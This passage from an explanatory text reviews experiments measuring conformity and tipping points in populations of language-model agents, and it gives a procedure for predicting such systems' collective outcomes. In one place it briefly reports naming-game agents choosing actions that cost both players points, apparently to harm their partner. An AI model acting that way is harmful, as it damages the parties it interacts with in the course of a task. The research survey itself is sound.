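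Other explanations can produce the same powers. Michard and Bouchaud rescale every curve to have the same total change, so a peak's height times its width measures the share of the change that falls within it. With a power of −1, this share is the same for every peak. With −2/3, it is about a fifth smaller for a peak half as wide. Imitation near its critical strength has this effect, but so would a sudden external change on top of a slow trend, if the countries with the most sudden change also had more of the slow one. The arrival of the contraceptive pill during a long decline in family size could fit that description. The estimate for phones is also uncertain because it rests on five data points.

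Applause is the best of the three cases because the hall was the same and the audiences were similar, with about 1,000 people each. Two of the endings took less than a second, which is as fast as the room's echo allows anyone to measure, so they may have been true jumps. But a performer leaving the stage can also silence a hall, so a better test would also record what happened on stage.

### Which data separate which explanation

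Each rival explanation requires its own kind of evidence:

| If the similarity might come from | Then |
|---|---|
| Shared circumstances | Compare classes in one school, or one group over time, and check behaviour that peers should not affect |
| The choice of company | Assign people to groups at random |
| Peers' traits | Change some members' incentives at random and observe the others |
| Habit | Follow individuals and include their own past choices |
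| Information about quality | Tell people the quality directly and see whether others' choices still matter |
| Prominence | Show how popular the options are, but in random order |

Evidence of influence is not yet evidence of a tipping point. Several findings would count against a claim that one exists at, say, 30 per cent:

- Many similar groups stay near 30 per cent for years. An unstable share should drive them away in both directions.
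- A temporary campaign takes a group well past 30 per cent and lasts for many rounds of decisions, yet the group returns to its old level afterwards.
- The estimated βJ is clearly below the critical value, after allowing for the coding of choices and for switching costs.
- The gap between high and low groups disappears once the analyst accounts for differences in their circumstances.

The most convincing test of a supposed tipping point is to randomly assign similar groups to start above or below it, then wait. If all the groups end up with the same share of members choosing the option, there is no second stable outcome within the range of starting points, even if the response looked steep in the original data.

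## Measuring conformity in populations of language-model agents

Researchers can rarely show the same person a group split 50–50, then 60–40, then 90–10, and record her choice each time, but they can do this with language models thousands of times in an afternoon. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in a text, called a prompt, and produces a reply. In the experiments below, each agent is a copy of such a model, and its reply counts as its choice. Because the analyst controls everything an agent sees, she can measure its response to any split, use those measurements to predict how the group will behave, and then check the prediction by letting the agents respond to one another.

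### A list of opinions

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, start with a group of N agents split evenly between two opinions with meaningless names, k and z. At each step they pick one agent at random and show it a list of all the others, under random names, with the opinion each supports. The prompt describes the others as friends and asks which opinion the agent wants to support. It includes no reward for agreeing and no reason to prefer either opinion. Agents have no memory, and the list leaves out the chosen agent's current opinion. A round is N such steps.

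The probability of choosing an opinion when the others' average is m closely follows

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

which is the choice probability of the static two-option model without a private payoff. The fitted β absorbs the interaction strength, so it corresponds to K = βJ in earlier sections. At a fitted β of 2, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the majority 69 per cent of the time. Despite the physicists' name for 1/β, this has little to do with a model's "temperature" setting, which controls how randomly it picks its words. Raising that setting from 0.2 to 1 barely changed the curve.

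De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models, in versions dating from mid-2023 to June 2024. With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Llama 3 70B (April 2024) reached it in some runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) and Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that showed no measurable tendency to follow the majority. Across the ten models, β correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge and language understanding.

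### The size at which agreement fails

In these models, β falls as the group grows. An early version of the paper defines the critical group size as the number of agents N at which β reaches 1. This size is about 50 for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o (May 2024). For GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), β was well above 1 even at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

The time to reach unanimity shows a similar pattern. It grows slowly with N in small groups, then rises sharply for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o as the groups approach each model's critical size. For GPT-4 Turbo it keeps growing slowly up to 1,000 agents, much as the theory predicts for β = 3.75. The evidence for the largest groups is limited to three runs at 500 agents and one at 1,000.

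The current version uses a stricter criterion, β = ½ ln N, because a group can have a lasting majority without ever being unanimous. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent still picks the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is about Ne^(−2β), which equals one when β = ½ ln N. At β = 1.5, for example, the stable majority is 93 per cent in any large group, but a group of 50 would be unanimous about a twentieth of the time and a group of 1,000 almost never. The stricter criterion lowers the critical size to about 30 for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o.

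De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships a person can maintain, usually put at 150 to 250. They conclude that some models coordinate beyond human scale, but Dunbar's number does not measure how a thousand people would respond to a list of letters.

### Why longer lists weaken the response

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) asked six models the same question and explained the critical size differently. The consistency condition has a lopsided solution whenever β is above 1, so a critical size exists only if β falls below 1 as the group grows and the list gets longer. GPT-4o had the stronger response, with a β of about 7, but its β declined, so it loses its majority beyond a critical size of about 900. DeepSeek's chat model had a β of only about 1.9, but it stayed there, so Itkin reports no critical size.

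| Model | De Marzo and colleagues, β = 1 | De Marzo and colleagues, β = ½ ln N | Itkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (version 3 in the first study, 3.3 in the second; both 2024) | 50 | 30 | 1,600 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 150 | 80 | 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | above 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek chat model (queried in 2026) | not tested | not tested | no limit |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 (both 2026) | not tested | not tested | no limit |

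Itkin attributes the decline in β to how models read long lists. GPT-4o responds less to a narrow majority as the list grows. A model that responded only to proportions would treat 300 against 200 the same as 30 against 20, so its β would not depend on N. When Itkin added the two totals to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling.

De Marzo and colleagues had already tested whether counting explains their results by asking models for the most frequent letter in a sequence. In nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 76 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not follow the majority at all, was therefore at least as good at identifying one as the two models that did. Itkin's own control also suggests that counting is not the explanation, because GPT-4o did equally well at every list length when asked only which opinion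 was more common.

Both sets of results make sense if GPT-4o can compare the two sides when prompted to, but does so less reliably when prompted for an opinion. If so, calling this a limit of perception is a little misleading. A designer can still remove the effect of group size, at least for this model, by giving agents the totals.

The critical sizes are hard to compare. Itkin's figure for GPT-4o is six times the earlier one, although both use the criterion β = 1, and Itkin acknowledges that the method overestimates β in small groups. "No limit" means that a majority can last in a group of any size, even if the group is not unanimous. With β = 1.9, a majority of 97 per cent lasts at any size, but by the stricter criterion unanimity becomes unlikely beyond about 45 agents.

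### Newer models and opinions with content

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 mini, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Instead of letters, they used 100 pairs of real alternatives, from "pizza" and "pasta" to "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Models lean towards one side of many of these pairs, so the fitted curve needs a bias term:

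P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

This h is the private payoff of earlier sections divided by the interaction strength, and it has the same units as m. A bias of 0.2 therefore has the same effect as a 60–40 lead. Two stable outcomes exist if β is above 1 and |h| is below H/β, where H is the limit derived for the static model. At β = 3, a group can keep an opinion its members lean against unless the bias has a larger effect than a 72–28 lead.

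With groups of 50, more than 60 per cent of the pairs fell in this range for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Gemma 3 27B always moved to renewable energy, even when the group started strongly in favour of fossil fuels. For some other pairs, its final opinion depended on the starting split.

In three of the models, on three pairs of opinions, β stayed stable or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, rather than declining as it had before, and the bias tended to shrink. Together with Itkin's results for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, this suggests that the critical size was mainly a feature of 2023–24 models. A limit could still appear in longer lists or with other prompts.

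Other recent studies give agents more than a list. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), GPT-4o mini agents discussed a topic in free text. Conformity stayed between 55 and 65 per cent in groups of 10 to 40, but the prompt told dissenting agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so some of them conformed because they were instructed to. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents on a network saw only their neighbours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, and Mistral Large (July 2024) followed local majorities most strongly. Even so, Mistral groups sometimes got stuck without reaching overall agreement, with most agents surrounded by others of the same colour. A high β measured with a full list would not have predicted this failure to agree.

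### Conventions between pairs of agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a version of the naming game that Centola and colleagues ran with human participants. The names are letters, and both agents in a pair gain 100 points if their names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt includes its last few interactions, usually five, but does not mention that the agent belongs to a larger population.

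With 24 agents and ten possible names, all four models tested settled on a shared name. Three did so within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2 70B (2023) took longer. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

The groups favoured particular names even when individual agents did not. Llama 3.1 70B agents without any memory chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split, yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias comes from how agents respond to mixed experience, so testing only their first choices would not detect it. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while an agent with the same history but with the names swapped chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

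Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other name. The table shows what share of the population had to be committed to overturn an established name.

| Model | To overturn the name groups favour | To overturn the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 12.5% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 21% | 21% |
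| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 42% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes close to the 25 per cent found with people, but the spread suggests that this is a coincidence. In Llama 3.1 groups, the less favoured name collapsed without any committed agents, so it was never a stable equilibrium. For most models, the committed agents had only 30 rounds, and a smaller group might have succeeded with more time. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the required share depends on the model and the pair of conventions, and that it becomes constant only in large populations.

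Larger groups are also more predictable in this game. Flint, Aiello and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and three other models in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). For GPT-4o and one pair of words, the favoured word won 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of runs in successively larger populations. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

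Group size has a different effect in each experiment, so this result need not conflict with the earlier finding that large groups struggle to agree. In the list experiment, a larger group means a longer prompt, which can change how an agent responds. In the naming game, an agent sees five past interactions whatever the population size, so a larger population doesn't change how it responds and only reduces the influence of chance.

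### What a response curve leaves open

These experiments measure how often a language model gives a certain reply to a certain text. The static model derives the same curve from people who weigh the payoff of agreement against their tastes, but a good fit does not show that a language model does anything similar. The list experiment had no payoff to weigh. The language model may be continuing a pattern in the text, or following an implicit suggestion that friends should agree. The fitted β is enough to predict the group's behaviour in either case.

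The naming game does state a payoff, but the model has to say which action "Player 1" should pick, so its reply is advice to a fictional player. Ashery and colleagues also report that agents sometimes chose an action that would make both players lose points, apparently to harm the partner. Doubling all the points would directly test whether agents weigh payoffs as the logistic model assumes. If they do, the fitted β should double. If β stays the same, there is little reason to interpret it as a payoff.

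Foresight needs a separate test, because agents in these experiments respond only to the present list or to past interactions. An analyst could show agents the same list in two prompts, telling them in one that the final vote is two rounds away and in the other that it is twenty rounds away. A consistent difference in their responses would suggest that expectations matter, though it could also be a reaction to the wording. If there is no such difference, the myopic model is sufficient. Showing that agents intend to coordinate is even harder, since agents that copy the majority for any reason will end up coordinated.

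As with human populations, the curve also does not show which of two stable outcomes is better for the agents (if that question has an answer) or for the system's users.

### A procedure for a given system

Suppose a company plans to have 200 agents choose between two file formats, and each agent will see what the others currently use. The analyst can predict the outcome before the system goes live:

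1. Fix the conditions. Record the exact model version, the temperature setting, what agents see and remember, and whether the model reasons before answering.
2. Measure the response. Write prompts in which 5, 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 and 95 per cent of the others use the first format, for groups of 20, 200 and 1,000. Ask each question many times.
3. Vary the wording, the names of the formats and the order of the list. Keep the results for each version separate.
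4. Predict the outcome. Find the shares that reproduce themselves and check which are stable. Then simulate 200 agents with the measured probabilities to see how long they take and how often chance decides. Write the prediction down.
5. Run the real agents from several starting shares, including some on each side of any predicted tipping point, and compare.

The second step needs a lot of data near the threshold. Telling β = 1 from β = 1.2 with a 60–40 list requires detecting a difference of 1.9 percentage points, which takes about 2,700 replies. A 75–25 list needs only about 550, but the result then depends more on the curve having the assumed shape.

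When agents have a short memory, a researcher can measure the model's response to every possible history. With two names and a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 histories. Flint and colleagues recorded the probabilities that the model assigns to the two names after each history, then used them to simulate large populations without calling the model again. These simulations closely matched runs that called the model directly.

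The third step matters because wording can change the curve. In De Marzo and colleagues' first study, the hyperbolic tangent did not fit Llama 3 70B's curve under two of five wordings. In the 2026 study, the curve kept its shape under all five wordings, but β and h shifted enough to move some pairs of opinions into or out of the range with two stable outcomes.

The first study swapped the two names at random to cancel any preference for a letter. This works for studying conformity in general, but it can mislead an analyst whose real system has fixed names. For example, if β is 2 and the bias h is 0.5, averaging over the swapped names gives a curve with a slope of only 0.84 at an even split. From that slope, the analyst would predict that the group stays divided, when nearly all agents would choose the favoured name.

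The reasoning setting can matter more than the wording. The 2026 study turned reasoning off or down to a minimum in the models that offer it, so its figures may not apply to those models with reasoning on. Itkin found that letting DeepSeek's model reason first changed the correlation between unemployment and inflation in a simulated economy from −0.43 to −0.73, with the rest of the wording unchanged.

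The full run is essential because small errors in the response can become large errors in the outcome. At a 60–40 split, curves with β = 0.95 and β = 1.05 differ by one percentage point, but the first predicts an even split and the second a lasting majority of 69 per cent. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that, with eight models, a standard averaging rule predicted single steps reasonably well but sent the group to the wrong final opinion. De Marzo and colleagues (2026) had better results. For each of the nine models and 20 pairs of opinions, they started groups ten times with 95 per cent holding the opinion the model was biased against. The fitted curves correctly separated the pairs for which that majority persisted from those for which it dissolved.

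If the company later replaces some of the agents with another model, the analyst has to measure and test the mixed group as well. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) grouped 12 agents of a larger model with 12 of a smaller one from the same family and gave each set its own starting label. The smaller model's agents moved most of the way to the larger model's label, while the larger model's agents moved much less toward the other label. The outcome of an even split between two models can therefore be predictable, even if neither label has an advantage of its own.
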